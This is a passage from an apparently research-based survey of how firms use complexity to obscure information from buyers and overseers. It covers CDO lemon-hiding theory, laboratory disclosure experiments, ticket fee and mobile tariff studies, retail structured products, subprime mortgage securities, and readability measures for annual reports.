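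Size is another problem, because the theorems describe what happens as the market grows without limit. The paper states that most of the effects are already significant when the numbers are in the thousands. But one set of sizes it uses for CDO², taken literally, requires more lemon loans than the bank would have unless there were over three billion loan classes. Keith Irwin, commenting on the CITP post, objected that the paper never worked out how long it would take to check real CDOs, and that an approximate answer might be good enough for a buyer. Barak conceded that he and his co-authors had not studied actual derivatives in depth, but argued that real-world complications should make the problem harder.

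The paper is also not evidence that any bank did this. It describes faulty pricing models as probably the right explanation for the financial crisis. It also points out that rating agencies relied on simple simulations, which might have missed even a cluster that known methods could find, so a bank in the 2000s would hardly have needed one that was computationally hard to detect. In the best-known allegation from the period, the SEC alleged that Goldman Sachs let a short-seller, who stood to gain if the mortgages failed, help choose bad ones for a product called Abacus. The buyers, who did not know how Goldman had made the selection, lost almost $1 billion. That scheme would have relied on withheld information, not on computation. Empirical studies can show that some securitised products did worse than buyers expected, but they would struggle to detect a planted cluster, which is designed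 to look like chance.

It is also unclear how often a bank would want to hide bad loans this way. In UVAstudent's 2010 thread *Computational Complexity and Financial Derivatives*, on a quantitative finance forum, one member argued that anyone who knows which loans are bad could profit from that more easily than by hiding them in a complicated CDO. This is probably true of a trader, who can bet against the loans, but less so of a lender that already owns them and wants to pass them on. Reputation might restrain the lender. Arora, Barak and colleagues agree in their conference slides, *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives*, that reputation could solve any lemon problem, but they quote Alan Greenspan's 2008 admission that he had been wrong to trust banks to protect their own shareholders.

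### Designs that resist the trick

The trick works because an ordinary CDO depends on the total number of defaults, which a small bloc of lemons can shift. The 2009 version of the paper describes payout rules that are harder to shift this way, including one based on whether the number of loans repaid is odd or even. A few lemons barely change the probability of either result, because a single uncertain loan can still flip it. But under this rule an investor could lose money because one more borrower had repaid, and a seller who controlled the last loan to be settled could choose the outcome.

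A more natural rule puts loans in groups of three. A group passes if at least two of its loans pay, three groups form a larger group that passes if at least two of them do, and so on until one group contains the whole pool. With nine loans, a bank needs four well-placed lemons to guarantee failure, and with 729 it needs 64. The number of lemons needed grows faster than the square root of the pool's size, so in large pools the cluster has to be denser and buyers can find it once the defaults are known. The advantage is modest for pools of a few hundred loans. In the version the paper analyses, the product also pays out only half the time, which would not suit a pension fund looking for a safe investment. Arora and colleagues call the idea "very preliminary" in their slides.

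Another option is a contract that fines the seller heavily if anyone later finds a cluster. But real products have to meet various constraints, so a seller might create a cluster by accident and not know. If the fine only equalled the price of the product, a buyer who found a cluster could also say nothing, keep the product if it did well and demand the money back if it didn't.

### Making the producer supply the proof

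An overseer can reverse the asymmetry by making the producer do the hard part. If a seller reveals the factors of a 1,000-digit number, anyone can confirm them with one multiplication. Computer scientists use the term "certificate" for an answer that can be checked quickly. A regulator could allow the unemployment contract only if the seller attached the factors, so that understanding it would take almost no work instead of being impossible.

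A list of the products and classes in a rigged pool's cluster is enough to prove that the cluster exists, but an honest bank needs to prove that there is no cluster, and computer scientists believe there is no simple way to do that.

The bank can instead prove how it built the products. Arora and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a trusted public authority could generate the random numbers used to assign loans to products. The bank would publish its list of loans before the draw, and afterwards anyone could rerun the assignment and compare it with the products on sale. Even with 400,000 loans, the check takes one pass through the list and doesn't require knowing which loans are bad. A reader of the CITP post proposed a version that needs no authority, in which one side supplies the random number generator and the other supplies the rule for applying it, as when one person cuts a cake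 and the other chooses a slice.

This works only if the bank has no discretion outside the published procedure. If it must also limit how many loans in a product come from one region, for example, the procedure has to include that limit, or the bank could use it as an excuse to move loans around. The check also covers only how loans are assigned to products, so a bank that listed only bad loans would pass. An overseer can insist on such a procedure only if it has the power to refuse products that lack one, including honest products that no fixed procedure could produce.

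## Laboratory experiments on complex disclosures and products

A real company can nearly always claim that its documents are long because its business is complicated or because the rules require it. Laboratory experiments can rule out both explanations.

### True reports that are hard to read

*Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) reduces the problem to a two-player game. The sender sees a secret number from 1 to 10, and the receiver has to guess it. The receiver earns most for an exact guess, while the sender earns more the higher the guess, whatever the secret number is. The sender can't lie and chooses only how many numbers the report will contain, from 1 to 20. The computer then picks that many whole numbers between −10 and 10 that add up to the secret number, so a report with one number shows the answer. The receiver has 60 seconds to add up the numbers without paper or a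 calculator.

The main sessions had 294 subjects, none older than 25, at a Harvard Business School laboratory. Each played 30 rounds with changing partners, sometimes as sender and sometimes as receiver. After every round, both players learned the secret number, the length of the report and the guess. The stakes were small. An exact guess earned the receiver 73 cents, and a sender whose receiver guessed 10 instead of 1 earned about $1.09 more.

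Milgrom's unravelling argument predicts that every sender with a secret number above 1 will send a simple report, because receivers will assume that a long one hides a 1. But senders used more than five numbers in their reports 57% of the time. Over 72% of senders with a secret number of 1 or 2 used at least 15 numbers, while over 72% of those with a 9 or 10 used five or fewer.

Practice made the pattern stronger. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, the average report of a 1 grew from 14.5 numbers to 16.0, while the average report of a 10 shrank from 5.8 to 2.5. The senders had no business need for long reports and no rule required them, so this is strong evidence that they intended to hide low numbers.

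Senders with a bad number (3 or less) sent a short, plain report 16% of the time, and this share did not fall with experience. Jin and colleagues suspect that some subjects thought plain reporting was the right thing to do. When these subjects were receivers, they tended to guess one too high after a plain report, which rewarded the sender at their own expense.

A long report cost the sender no more than a short one, but receivers who finished in time spent an average of 43 seconds on a report of 20 numbers, compared with 9 seconds on a report of one number. Across all rounds, receivers' average error was 1.28 for the long reports and 0.24 for the short ones.

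### The mistakes receivers made

Most receivers could add up the numbers in a report, and the median guess was correct for every secret number. But the mistakes receivers made with long reports favoured the senders. When reports contained 20 numbers, the secret number averaged 3.5 and receivers' guesses averaged 4.1.

Part of this gap came from the time limit. About 10% of receivers with a 20-number report ran out of time, and the computer then entered a random guess for them. Random guesses average 5.5, which benefits senders hiding a low number. Excluding these cases reduces the overestimate from 0.66 to 0.48.

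Complexity mainly benefited the senders with the most to hide. Measured from the lowest possible payoff, those with a 2 earned 71% more than they would have if receivers had known the truth. This gain came to about 12 cents a round. Senders with a 5 gained under 2%, and those with a 6 or more earned slightly less than they would have with informed receivers.

Long reports were still worth reading. The frequencies that Jin and colleagues report imply that a receiver who ignored every report of 15 or more numbers and always guessed 3 would have been wrong by about 1.9 on average, compared with 1.1 for the actual receivers.

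### Why suspicion was not enough

Jin and colleagues tested whether receivers guessed too high because they did not realise that long reports usually hide bad news. After the last round, they asked subjects what the average secret number had been behind reports of 16 to 20 numbers. The average answer was 2.5 and the true figure was 3.6, so subjects were, on average, too suspicious. Only 12.6% gave an answer that was too high. Yet when the same people had faced such reports in the game, their average guess was 4.2.

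The other explanation is overconfidence. Jin and colleagues gave 160 of the subjects four sums of 20 numbers each, and paid them $4 if a randomly chosen answer was right. Subjects got about two-thirds of the sums right, but 34% overestimated their score.

Suppose a receiver adds up a long report and gets 7. In the experiment, only about 5% of reports with 15 or more numbers added up to 7, while 56% added up to 1, 2 or 3, so the receiver should consider that the sum might be wrong. Receivers who are too sure of their arithmetic will guess 7 even if they know that senders use long reports to hide low numbers.

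On long reports, subjects guessed about 0.24 higher for each question by which they overestimated their score, and about 0.25 higher for each point by which they overestimated the average hidden number. Jin and colleagues then built a model of a receiver who makes arithmetic errors and occasionally guesses at random, and added each trait to it in turn. The table shows the average guess minus the true number for reports of 15 or more numbers.

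| | Secret number 1–3 | Secret number 4–7 | Secret number 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual receivers | +0.77 | +0.10 | −0.89 |
| Model with correct beliefs | +0.71 | −0.18 | −1.66 |
| Model with 12.6% naive receivers | +0.73 | −0.15 | −1.55 |
| Model with overconfident receivers | +0.75 | +0.02 | −0.90 |

Overconfidence clearly fits the data better than naivety. But the model with correct beliefs already predicts most of the overestimate for the lowest numbers. Nobody can guess below 1, so when the true number is 1, every wrong guess is too high. Complexity would therefore help senders with very bad news even if receivers understood the game and their own limits.

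The improvement from adding overconfidence may also partly reflect justified confidence. The basic model assumes that all receivers expect to make errors at the same average rate, but the 64% of subjects who got at least three sums right in the test had good reason to trust their arithmetic.

In an earlier draft of *Complex Disclosure*, Jin and colleagues wrote that receivers understood that complexity hid bad news, and attributed the success of this tactic to overconfidence. The version published in *Management Science* states only that the receivers' mistakes "could be driven by" naivety or overconfidence.

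Telling people what to expect may not help much. In an extra test, 70 subjects added up long reports after learning exactly how often each number would come up. They still overestimated the 1s by 0.95 on average, compared with 1.33 during the game, and the sample was too small to show whether this was a real improvement.

### Products with hidden add-ons

In Jin and colleagues' game, complexity never benefits the receiver, but real products often become complicated because sellers add things that customers want. *Obfuscation in Competitive Markets* (Fehr and Wu, 2025) compares these two cases in an experimental market where six sellers compete for buyers over 20 periods.

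Each seller announces a headline price for a basic product and can attach extra features. Buyers can see the headline price at once, but have to spend time looking up what each feature is worth and what it costs. The experiment has three versions:

- In one, features add real value. For example, a feature might cost the seller 4 to provide and be worth 10 to the buyer (invented figures).
- In another, features add no value and only split the price into more pieces.
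- In the control version, buyers see the overall net value of every product directly, so there is nothing to obfuscate.

In the control market, prices fell to the cost of production within a few periods, and buyers almost always found the best offer. When features added value, prices stayed above cost. In a 2023 draft, Fehr and Wu estimate that even after prices had settled, sellers kept about a third of the total surplus, which is the difference between what products are worth to buyers and what they cost to make. Of the buyers' losses, 58% came from high prices on even the best product, 37% from failing to find that product, and 5% from sellers providing features inefficiently.

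Sellers kept this profit because buyers examined few products and features. In 40% of cases, buyers examined at most one product, and in roughly another 45% they examined two or three. Buyers who looked at more products checked fewer features of each. Sellers responded by listing the best features first and the worst last, where many buyers never looked. They also used more features than they needed to create the value they offered.

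These last two findings can help an investigator distinguish business need from concealment. The features were worth having, so their existence does not show an intent to conceal. The order in which sellers listed them and the addition of unnecessary ones are much better evidence of intent.

The results partly support Gabaix and Laibson's model of shrouded prices. As in the hotel example, sellers ended up offering the basic product below cost and making their money on extras. Unlike the hotels, however, they did not compete away all their profit from extras by lowering the basic price. Some buyers seem to have distrusted very low headline prices, which would have weakened the pressure to cut them. But enough buyers compared features to stop sellers from charging the maximum for them.

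In half of the markets where features added no value, sellers kept their products complicated and took about as much from buyers as in the version with useful features. In the other half, complexity declined until buyers received nearly all the surplus. Buyers there avoided complicated products even when simpler ones had the same price and value.

Fehr and Wu attribute this to buyers learning what complexity implied about a product's value. A product with many features is usually a worse deal when the features add nothing, so avoiding it makes sense, but it is usually a better deal when they add value. Obfuscation is therefore more stable when the added features are useful. Fehr and Wu call obfuscation in markets without useful features "fragile", but half of these markets stayed complicated for all 20 periods, so competition does not reliably remove it.

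*Pricing and obfuscation with complexity averse consumers* (Edwards, 2018) cites an experiment in which people chose simple tariffs over more complicated ones that would have been better for them.

### Whether protecting buyers makes sellers obfuscate more

Gu and Wenzel's theory predicts that firms may add complexity when a policy helps consumers see through it (see the section on economic models). *Putting on a Tight Leash and Levelling Playing Field* (Gu and Wenzel, 2015) tested a version of this prediction with 168 subjects in Düsseldorf. Each subject played a seller for 25 rounds and earned about €13 for an hour. A computer played the 100 buyers, so the experiment measures only how sellers behave.

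In each round of Gu and Wenzel's experiment, two sellers first decided whether to obfuscate, which was free, and then set prices of up to 100. Each seller who obfuscated made some buyers ignore prices instead of choosing the lowest one. Most of these confused buyers went to the better-known seller. Gu and Wenzel compared a baseline with a consumer-protection policy that halved the number of buyers each seller could confuse, and with a market in which the two sellers were almost equally well known. The results are from the last ten rounds.

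| | Baseline | Consumer protection | More equal sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers confused by each seller who obfuscates | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Better-known seller's share of confused buyers | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| How often the better-known seller obfuscated | 97% | 94% | 95% |
| How often the other seller obfuscated | 7% | 43% | 58% |
| Average number of confused buyers | 41.6 | 27.4 | 61.1 |
| Average price paid | 69.0 | 50.5 | 74.5 |

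The policy led the lesser-known seller to obfuscate far more often, but buyers were better off because each attempt confused fewer of them. A regulator who judged the policy by how many firms obfuscated would wrongly conclude that it had failed. Making the sellers more equal, which sounds like good competition policy, increased confusion. It probably raised prices too, though the rise in the average price was small enough that it could be due to chance.

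The policy might work less well outside the laboratory. The model predicted that under consumer protection the lesser-known seller would always obfuscate, which would leave the number of confused buyers and the price unchanged. Gu and Wenzel think envy held these sellers back. When the lesser-known seller obfuscated as well, it earned about 6 cents more per round, but its rival earned about 20 cents more. A firm that cares only about its own profit would obfuscate for the extra 6 cents. The rate of obfuscation was also still rising, and passed 60% towards the end.

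Laboratory evidence on the effects of competition is no more settled than the theory. According to Gu and Wenzel, Kalaycı found in a 2012 experiment that adding sellers did not change how much complexity each one chose, contrary to Carlin's model. Normann and Wenzel found in a 2014 experiment that sellers hid the price of an add-on only in markets with few competitors.

### How far the results apply to overseers

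The participants who misread reports in Jin and colleagues' experiment were young, and 72% were undergraduates. In Gu and Wenzel's experiment, the buyers were simulated by software. So neither experiment tested how a trained examiner reads complex disclosures.

Training should reduce mistakes, but it is less clear whether it reduces overconfidence. Jin and colleagues cite research showing that people overestimate their own performance more on harder tasks, and reading a bank's accounts is much harder than adding 20 numbers. Their results also suggest that suspicion alone offers limited protection. An examiner who knows that complicated filings tend to hide problems can still work through one, find nothing, and trust that conclusion too much.

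Overseers also lack buyers' best defence against complexity, which is to switch sellers. In half of Fehr and Wu's markets, complexity that added no value declined because buyers switched, but a tax authority can't exchange a taxpayer with complicated affairs for one with simpler affairs.

The effect of time pressure depends on what happens when time runs out. In Jin and colleagues' game, the computer then guessed at random, which helped senders whose number was 1. If it had guessed 1 instead, no sender would have gained from using up the receiver's time. Many overseers have a default that favors the firm even more, because an unfinished examination usually ends in no action unless the firm needs approval first.

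The habit of hiding bad features at the bottom of a list probably carries over from shoppers to examiners, because an examiner with too few hours also has to stop before the end. Unlike a shopper, an examiner can plan for this by checking items at random instead of starting at the top. The firm would then gain nothing from the order of the list, though it would still gain from its length.

Unlike the receivers, examiners can also ask questions and use tools. A calculator would have made a report of 20 numbers almost as easy to read as a report of one. Jin and colleagues propose an experiment that offers receivers a calculator for a fee, and they expect overconfident people to undervalue it. An agency that overrates its staff could make the same mistake when it decides whether to pay for specialists or software.

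Even readers who can understand a disclosure may choose not to read it. In the experiments in *Coordinated Inattention and Disclosure Complexity* (Qu, Williams and colleagues, 2024), players had a reason to match each other's choices. Those able to understand an additional disclosure became less likely to analyse it, especially if they believed that others would not understand it. The players' position seems closer to that of investors, who profit by anticipating other investors' choices, than to that of an examiner. The finding could still matter to an overseer that relies on investors to notice problems first.

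## Market data on complex prices and financial products

Market data show how much real firms can earn from complexity. Researchers usually have to rule out other reasons for the complexity one by one, but this was easier with concert tickets because the seller had run its own experiment.

### Ticket fees shown early or late

Until 2015, StubHub showed visitors the full price of a ticket from the start, including required fees of roughly 15%. It then began showing some visitors only the ticket price and adding the fees later in the purchase. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analysed the results. StubHub randomly assigned several million people to the two versions, so the groups should have differed only in when they learned about the fees.

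Blake and colleagues found that visitors who didn't see the fees upfront were 14% more likely to buy and spent about 21% more in total. These figures imply that the average purchase was about 6% larger, which makes sense if buyers compare seats by the displayed price. With a 15% fee, seats listed at $100 and $140 look $40 apart but are really $46 apart, so the better seat seems a better deal than it is. Blake and colleagues attribute at least 28% of the difference in revenue to buyers choosing better tickets. Sellers responded by listing higher-quality tickets when the site hid the fees.

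The tickets and the fees were the same in both versions, so no business need or complicated rule can account for the difference. In a 2018 draft, Blake and colleagues report that the effect lasted beyond the first purchase and reached experienced users, whereas Gabaix and Laibson expected customers to learn about any particular fee after falling for it once. Records of what people clicked on suggest that the effect lasted because hiding the fees made it difficult to compare prices.

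According to the same 2018 draft, StubHub supplied the data and at least one researcher disclosed a potentially relevant financial relationship. The findings are unflattering to the company, so these ties seem unlikely to have biased them much. A bigger limitation is that the experiment covers only one site. Some visitors who left when they saw the full price may have bought elsewhere, perhaps from a seller that hid its fees, so the experiment could overstate how many sales the whole market would lose if every seller showed its fees early.

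The experiment is also relevant to intent, because it showed StubHub's managers how much each version earned. It does not explain the company's conduct in May 2025, which led to the FTC settlement, but StubHub could hardly claim that it didn't know how showing fees late affects buyers.

### Mobile tariffs that nobody should choose

UK mobile operators could confuse buyers even while showing every monthly price, because they sold thousands of tariffs and few people could find the cheapest. *Strategic Confusopoly* (Nicolle, Genakos and Kretschmer, 2025) covers almost every monthly contract on sale between January 2010 and September 2012, using data from Billmonitor, a price-comparison site that the telecoms regulator, Ofcom, had accredited. The data include 51,414 different tariffs and cover 29 of the 33 months. The number on sale rose from 2,118 in January 2010 to 12,573 a year later, as operators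 added data allowances and new smartphones.

Nicolle and colleagues looked for dominated products. A dominated product is worse than another offer from the same seller in every respect, or worse in one and better in none. They counted a tariff as dominated if the same operator charged less for another with the same calls, texts, data, contract length and upfront phone cost, and a similar phone subsidy. On average, about 13% of tariffs were dominated. Someone who understood the whole list would have no reason to choose one, so it's hard to see what business need they served. (The match is not perfect, because the two tariffs could include different phones. Stricter definitions that required the same brand or the same model gave similar results.)

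After adjusting for what each tariff included, Nicolle and colleagues found that prices rose until December 2010 and then fell, and that the share of dominated tariffs followed a similar path. Because dominated tariffs are expensive by definition and could have raised the average on their own, the researchers also looked only at tariffs that were not dominated when they went on sale. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of dominated tariffs was associated with prices about 44p a month higher for these tariffs before January 2011, and 18p higher afterwards. These amounts are small compared with the average tariff price of £33. Across all consumers, Nicolle and colleagues estimate that obfuscation cost between £57 million and £137 million over the three years even if nobody chose a dominated tariff, and up to £252 million if one customer in ten did.

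These estimates treat the whole association as an effect of obfuscation, although Nicolle and colleagues say that they cannot show this. They had no experiment and no data on what customers chose. Their strategy was to eliminate other explanations:

- Orange and T-Mobile merged in 2010, which might have raised prices, but a European Commission report found that prices fell by between 2% and 18% after the merger.
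- Operators might have charged more for distinctive tariffs, but tariffs became more alike throughout the period.
- Exclusive phones could have given some operators more power over prices, but most popular models were available from at least two operators.

Another possibility is that operators offered more tariffs because customers wanted more choice. When Nicolle and colleagues controlled for the number of tariffs on sale, the association before January 2011 fell by almost half, from 44p to 23p. After that date, it was too small to distinguish from zero. They consider the number of tariffs a minor factor, but their figures suggest it matters a good deal.

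The regression on the better tariffs has 140,797 observations, but the share of dominated tariffs varies only by month and by whether the contract includes a phone, so it takes at most 58 different values. With so few values, anything else that rose until early 2011 and then fell could produce a similar pattern.

Dominated tariffs also disappeared from sale sooner than others, which Nicolle and colleagues see as a sign that operators used them to confuse customers. But when an operator launches a cheaper version of a tariff, the old one becomes dominated until it is removed. Delays in removing old tariffs from a list of 12,000 could therefore produce short-lived dominated tariffs without any intent to confuse.

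Around December 2010, Three, the smallest operator, launched a simple tariff called The One Plan and advertised its transparency. Three's market share grew, and the other operators gradually withdrew their dominated tariffs. This seems to contradict Gabaix and Laibson's model of shrouded prices, in which an honest rival wins no customers by warning them about traps. However, Three was also by far the cheapest operator, with an average tariff of about £23 a month against £39.50 at Vodafone, so it might have grown even without a clearer tariff.

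Grocery data are harder still to interpret. *Strategic Obfuscation and Retail Pricing* (2020) uses scanner data from German and French shops to test whether firms sell many sizes and flavours of a product to make prices harder to compare. After controlling for other reasons why margins vary, the paper concludes that it "cannot rule out" obfuscation, which is much weaker than finding it.

### All-in pricing rules

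Two measures that took effect in 2025 require sellers to show the full price from the start. One, the FTC rule behind the StubHub settlement, covers live-event tickets and short-term lodging, such as hotel rooms. Sellers must display the total more prominently than other pricing information. They can leave taxes and shipping out of the total but must disclose these charges before the buyer agrees to pay.

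The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 goes further because it applies to nearly all sales to consumers. Since 6 April 2025 it has banned drip pricing, which means advertising a low price and adding mandatory charges during the purchase. A seller that can't work out the total price in advance must explain how it will calculate that price. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces the ban, can fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

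There is still little evidence of what either measure has achieved, but the StubHub experiment is a useful guide to what they might do. If showing fees late raises a site's revenue by 21%, a site that stops doing so loses about 17%. Few sellers would accept that loss while their rivals went on hiding fees, which is a good argument for a rule that binds all of them. Buyers could then compare prices, and some would buy cheaper tickets or none. The experiment can't show how sellers would respond once every site had to comply. They might cut their fees to compete, or fold them into the ticket price and charge the same total.

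Neither measure would have done much about the mobile tariffs, because a dominated tariff with an accurate monthly price satisfies both, and so would a list of 12,000 of them. When Ofcom returned to mobile contracts in 2018, it proposed almost the opposite of a single total, according to Nicolle and colleagues. Operators would show separately how much of the monthly price was for the phone and how much was for the service, because customers could not tell what they were paying for.

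### Investments sold to households

Buyers of some products can't easily tell whether the price is a good price, even when they know exactly what it is. Retail structured products are investments that banks sell to households, with payouts set by a fixed formula usually linked to a stock market index. *Catering to investors through product complexity* (Célérier and Vallée, 2016) covers 53,541 of them, sold in 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010 and worth about €1.45 trillion.

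The study measured complexity from short English descriptions of the payoff formulas, written in a consistent style by a commercial data provider. A program counted the features in each formula and the scenarios that could affect the payout, and measured the length of the description.

| | Unigarant (Germany, 2002) | Fixeo (France, 2010) |
|---|---|---|
| What the investor gets | After 5.5 years, the original investment plus half of any rise in the index | If the index is at or above its starting level after 18 months, 112% of the investment, and the product ends. Otherwise, after three years, 124% if the index is at or above its starting level, 100% if it is still at or above 60% of that level, and a loss matching the fall in the index if it is lower |
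| Features | 1 | 3 |
| Scenarios | 1 | 4 |
| Length of description | 226 characters | 636 characters |
| Headline rate | None | 8% a year |
| Can the investor lose everything? | No | Yes |

The headline rate is the yearly return in the best scenario, and banks often put it in the advertising or the product's name. Headline rates averaged 8.2%, while the benchmark five-year interest rate averaged 3.7%. After controlling for the bank, country, year and type of product, Célérier and Vallée found that each additional feature was associated with a headline rate about 0.29 percentage points higher. More complex products were also more likely to expose investors to a total loss.

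Célérier and Vallée calculated banks' hidden markups on 141 products linked to the same European index by subtracting the cost of reproducing each product's payoffs from its selling price. The markup averaged 0.76% a year, or about €380 on a €10,000 investment held for five years. Each additional feature added about 0.34 percentage points a year, or another €170 on the same investment. The fees that banks disclosed had no significant relationship with complexity, so the extra profit came from the payoff formula, where customers were least likely to notice it.

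The markups are estimates from a pricing model, which is most likely to be wrong about the most complicated formulas. The estimates also don't account for a bank's costs of designing and selling a product. Part of the extra markup could therefore be a fair charge for extra work, although that wouldn't explain why it never appeared in the disclosed fees.

Among more than 5,000 matured products, the more complex ones returned less to investors. Each additional feature was associated with a yearly return about 0.4 percentage points lower according to the regression table, or 0.58 according to the accompanying text. The average return was 2% a year, 1.7 points less than a risk-free investment would have earned. Products with higher headline rates did not have higher actual returns. These returns are not fully adjusted for risk, and many of the products matured around the financial crisis, so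 the poor average may partly reflect bad luck. That would not explain the markups, because Célérier and Vallée calculated them from conditions when the products went on sale.

The main rival explanation is that complicated formulas give households suitable risks they couldn't otherwise buy. Célérier and Vallée tested it by comparing countries with different interest rates. For each percentage point the benchmark rate was lower, the gap between the headline rate and the benchmark was 0.64 points wider. Where rates were lower, products were also more complex and more likely to expose investors to a total loss. This is consistent with banks trying to keep advertised returns attractive, whereas households have no obvious reason to want more complicated risks when interest rates fall.

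They also argue that savings banks sold more complex products than commercial banks, even though savings banks' customers have low to middle incomes and were unlikely to have the most complicated needs. However, their results show that private banks, which serve the wealthy, used nearly as many extra features as savings banks. This suggests that complexity was not aimed only at people who knew little about investing.

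Product complexity rose by more than 15% between 2002 and 2010, and tighter disclosure rules don't explain the increase. A 2007 European directive that tightened disclosure could have lengthened banks' prospectuses, so Célérier and Vallée used the data provider's descriptions instead. These descriptions stayed about the same length for products with identical features from before and after the directive.

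Even so, banks may have added the complexity to offer high headline rates rather than to confuse customers. To advertise 8% when safe investments pay 3%, a bank has to offer less in other scenarios, and every condition that does so makes the formula longer. Célérier and Vallée themselves describe complexity, in *What Drives Financial Complexity* (2013), as "a by-product of banks catering to yield-seeking investors". The bank still gains when customers don't understand the conditions.

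### Mortgage securities sold to institutions

Banks, funds and other professional investors, who should be harder to confuse than the general public, bought most of the securities that US firms created from subprime and similar mortgages before the 2008 crisis. In *Complexity in Structured Finance*, Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2016) examined deals from 1999 to 2007 that had no government-sponsored guarantee. Their sample covers about half the relevant deals on Bloomberg, a financial data service, and leaves out securities with fixed interest rates.

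The measure of complexity combines the number of securities in a deal, the number of groups of loans behind them, the length of the prospectus supplement (the document describing the deal), and the number of its pages on the loans and on how the deal divides up the money. An average deal had 16 securities and a supplement of 147 pages. The most complex had 68 securities, ten groups of loans and 391 pages. Deals grew more complex over the period, and their average number of securities rose from 11 in 1999 to 19 in 2006.

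By August 2013, 37% of the securities initially rated AAA, the top credit rating, had defaulted. Ghent and colleagues count any loss of principal or fall to a very low rating as a default, so a defaulted security had not necessarily lost much of its value. Among AAA securities, a one-standard-deviation increase in complexity was associated with a default rate 6.2 percentage points higher, about a sixth above the average. For securities with lower initial ratings, the increase was only 0.7 points, perhaps because so many of them defaulted anyway, and could have been due to chance.

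Buyers received no extra interest for this risk. Ghent and colleagues report in their 2016 draft that securities from more complex deals paid slightly less interest when issued. In the published version (2019), they conclude that yields were not higher and add that investors earned lower returns on the complex deals. Among securities with the same credit rating, those that paid more interest defaulted more often, so buyers had priced in some information about risk beyond the ratings. They had not priced in complexity, which anyone could have measured by counting pages.

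Issuers may also make deals complex out of business need, without any intent to distract investors, because a bank that starts with poor loans needs a more elaborate structure to make a safe security from them. Ghent and colleagues point out that if the structure worked, the loans in complex deals might default more often, but the securities should not. They therefore don't accept Furfine's earlier study of commercial mortgages as evidence of such intent, because it showed only that the loans in complex deals did worse.

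In their own test of the securities, complexity still predicted defaults after controlling for how the underlying loans had performed, and the effect was almost as large. Controlling for borrowers' credit scores and other features of the loans, which were available for about half the securities, reduced the effect by about a third. The effect also held when comparing deals from the same underwriter, the bank that arranged the sale, so it does not come from bad underwriters favouring complicated deals.

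Ghent and colleagues suspect that part of the effect of complexity came from the rules for dividing the money. While the loans were performing well, complicated rules could let cash that should have been kept to protect the senior tranches flow to the lowest-ranking ones. The issuer usually owned the lowest tranche, so it would have gained from this. The researchers inferred this from the default figures and did not trace payments through individual deals.

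Issuers' intent also has to be inferred from the data. Ghent and colleagues argue that issuers who knew the limits of buyers' understanding could sell weak securities at the price of strong ones. The data fit that account, but they would also fit if issuers were just as confused as buyers. Ghent and colleagues note that executives in the subprime business did not expect house prices to fall much either. An issuer who believed that every tranche was safe would have had little reason to hide anything, and might have added loan groups and securities because different investors asked for them.

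The most useful finding for regulators is that trained investors with money at stake missed a warning sign that was visible in advance. Arora and colleagues had shown how a bank could deceive buyers with a pattern that no computer could find, but ordinary length and intricacy seem to have been enough to mislead these investors. Examiners, who are paid to look for problems, may do better than investors who believed house prices would keep rising, but the result still suggests that expertise alone does not guarantee seeing through complexity.

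### Overseers in the data

All these studies measure what firms sold and what their customers paid or lost. None of them records an examination, a regulator's question that went unanswered, or a case that an agency dropped because it couldn't follow the documents. The consumer practices were also public. Ofcom, for example, could look up the same tariffs as any customer.

European structured products come closest to showing firms that escaped a rule, but they escaped it through their legal form rather than their complexity. The 2007 directive required sellers to check whether a complex product was suitable for the customer. As Célérier and Vallée explain, however, most structured products were set up as a regulated type of investment fund, which the directive treated as "non-complex" whatever the product's formula. A bank could therefore avoid the check without confusing a supervisor. Whether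 banks chose this legal form for that reason cannot be determined from the product data.

The same directive made sellers disclose their fees, and Célérier and Vallée suggest that this may have given banks more reason to build their profit into the formula. Banks would then be responding to regulation much like the seller in Persson's model, who is forced to write clearly and complicates the product itself. But complexity was already rising before 2007, and the directive came into force in many countries at once, just before the financial crisis, so its effect is very hard to isolate.

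Some regulators reacted to the complexity. Norway stopped sales of structured products to ordinary investors in 2008, and Belgium's regulator asked firms in 2011 to stop selling them the most complicated ones. In 2010 the French regulator limited formulas to three features if the investor could lose money. Researchers could test for evasion of such a limit by checking whether banks moved to products with exactly three features, or started guaranteeing the investor's money so that the limit no longer applied. Célérier and Vallée's data end in 2010, too early to show what the banks did.

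## Company filings that are hard to read or leave things out

Annual reports are a better place than price lists to look for complexity aimed at a regulator, since firms write price lists for customers and annual reports partly to meet a regulator's requirements. Most companies listed in the US file one every year on Form 10-K, and the SEC publishes them all. There are too many to read, so researchers use formulas to estimate how hard each one is to understand.

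### Measuring how hard a report is to read

The most common formula is the Fog index, which Robert Gunning developed. It combines the length of sentences with the share of words that have three or more syllables:

Fog = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

The score estimates how many years of formal education a reader needs to understand the text on first reading. A score of 12 to 14 is ideal, and 18 or more counts as unreadable.

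Suppose a US exporter writes, "The decrease in operating income was primarily attributable to unfavourable movements in foreign currency exchange rates." Five of the 16 words (operating, primarily, attributable, unfavourable and currency), or 31.25%, have at least three syllables, so the sentence's Fog score is 0.4 × (16 + 31.25), or 18.9. The exporter could have written, "We earned less mainly because the dollar rose," which has eight words, none of them long, and scores 3.2. The reader would also learn which way the currency moved.

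The example also shows a weakness of the formula, because "operating" and "currency" raise the score even though anyone who reads annual reports knows what they mean. Loughran and McDonald (2014), in *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures*, argue that the Fog index suits business documents badly. One of its two parts, the share of long words, is misspecified because business writing is full of long words that investors find easy, such as "corporation". The other, sentence length, is hard to measure because filings contain headings, lists and abbreviations that can confuse a computer program. Loughran and McDonald recommend using file size instead, which they found works better.

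File size is also a flawed measure of readability, because a large file may contain more information rather than more padding. A company with many businesses, for example, has more to report.

According to Loughran and McDonald, the SEC has considered using the Fog index to identify badly written filings. A company could easily lower its score by cutting its sentences in half, without necessarily making the filing clearer.

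### Poor results and difficult reports

The best-known study of this kind is Li (2008), *Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence*. A 2006 draft covers 55,719 annual reports filed between 1994 and 2004. Their average Fog score was 19.4, compared with 15.2 for the editorials that the Wall Street Journal ran in June 2005. The average report had about 31,000 words, not counting tables.

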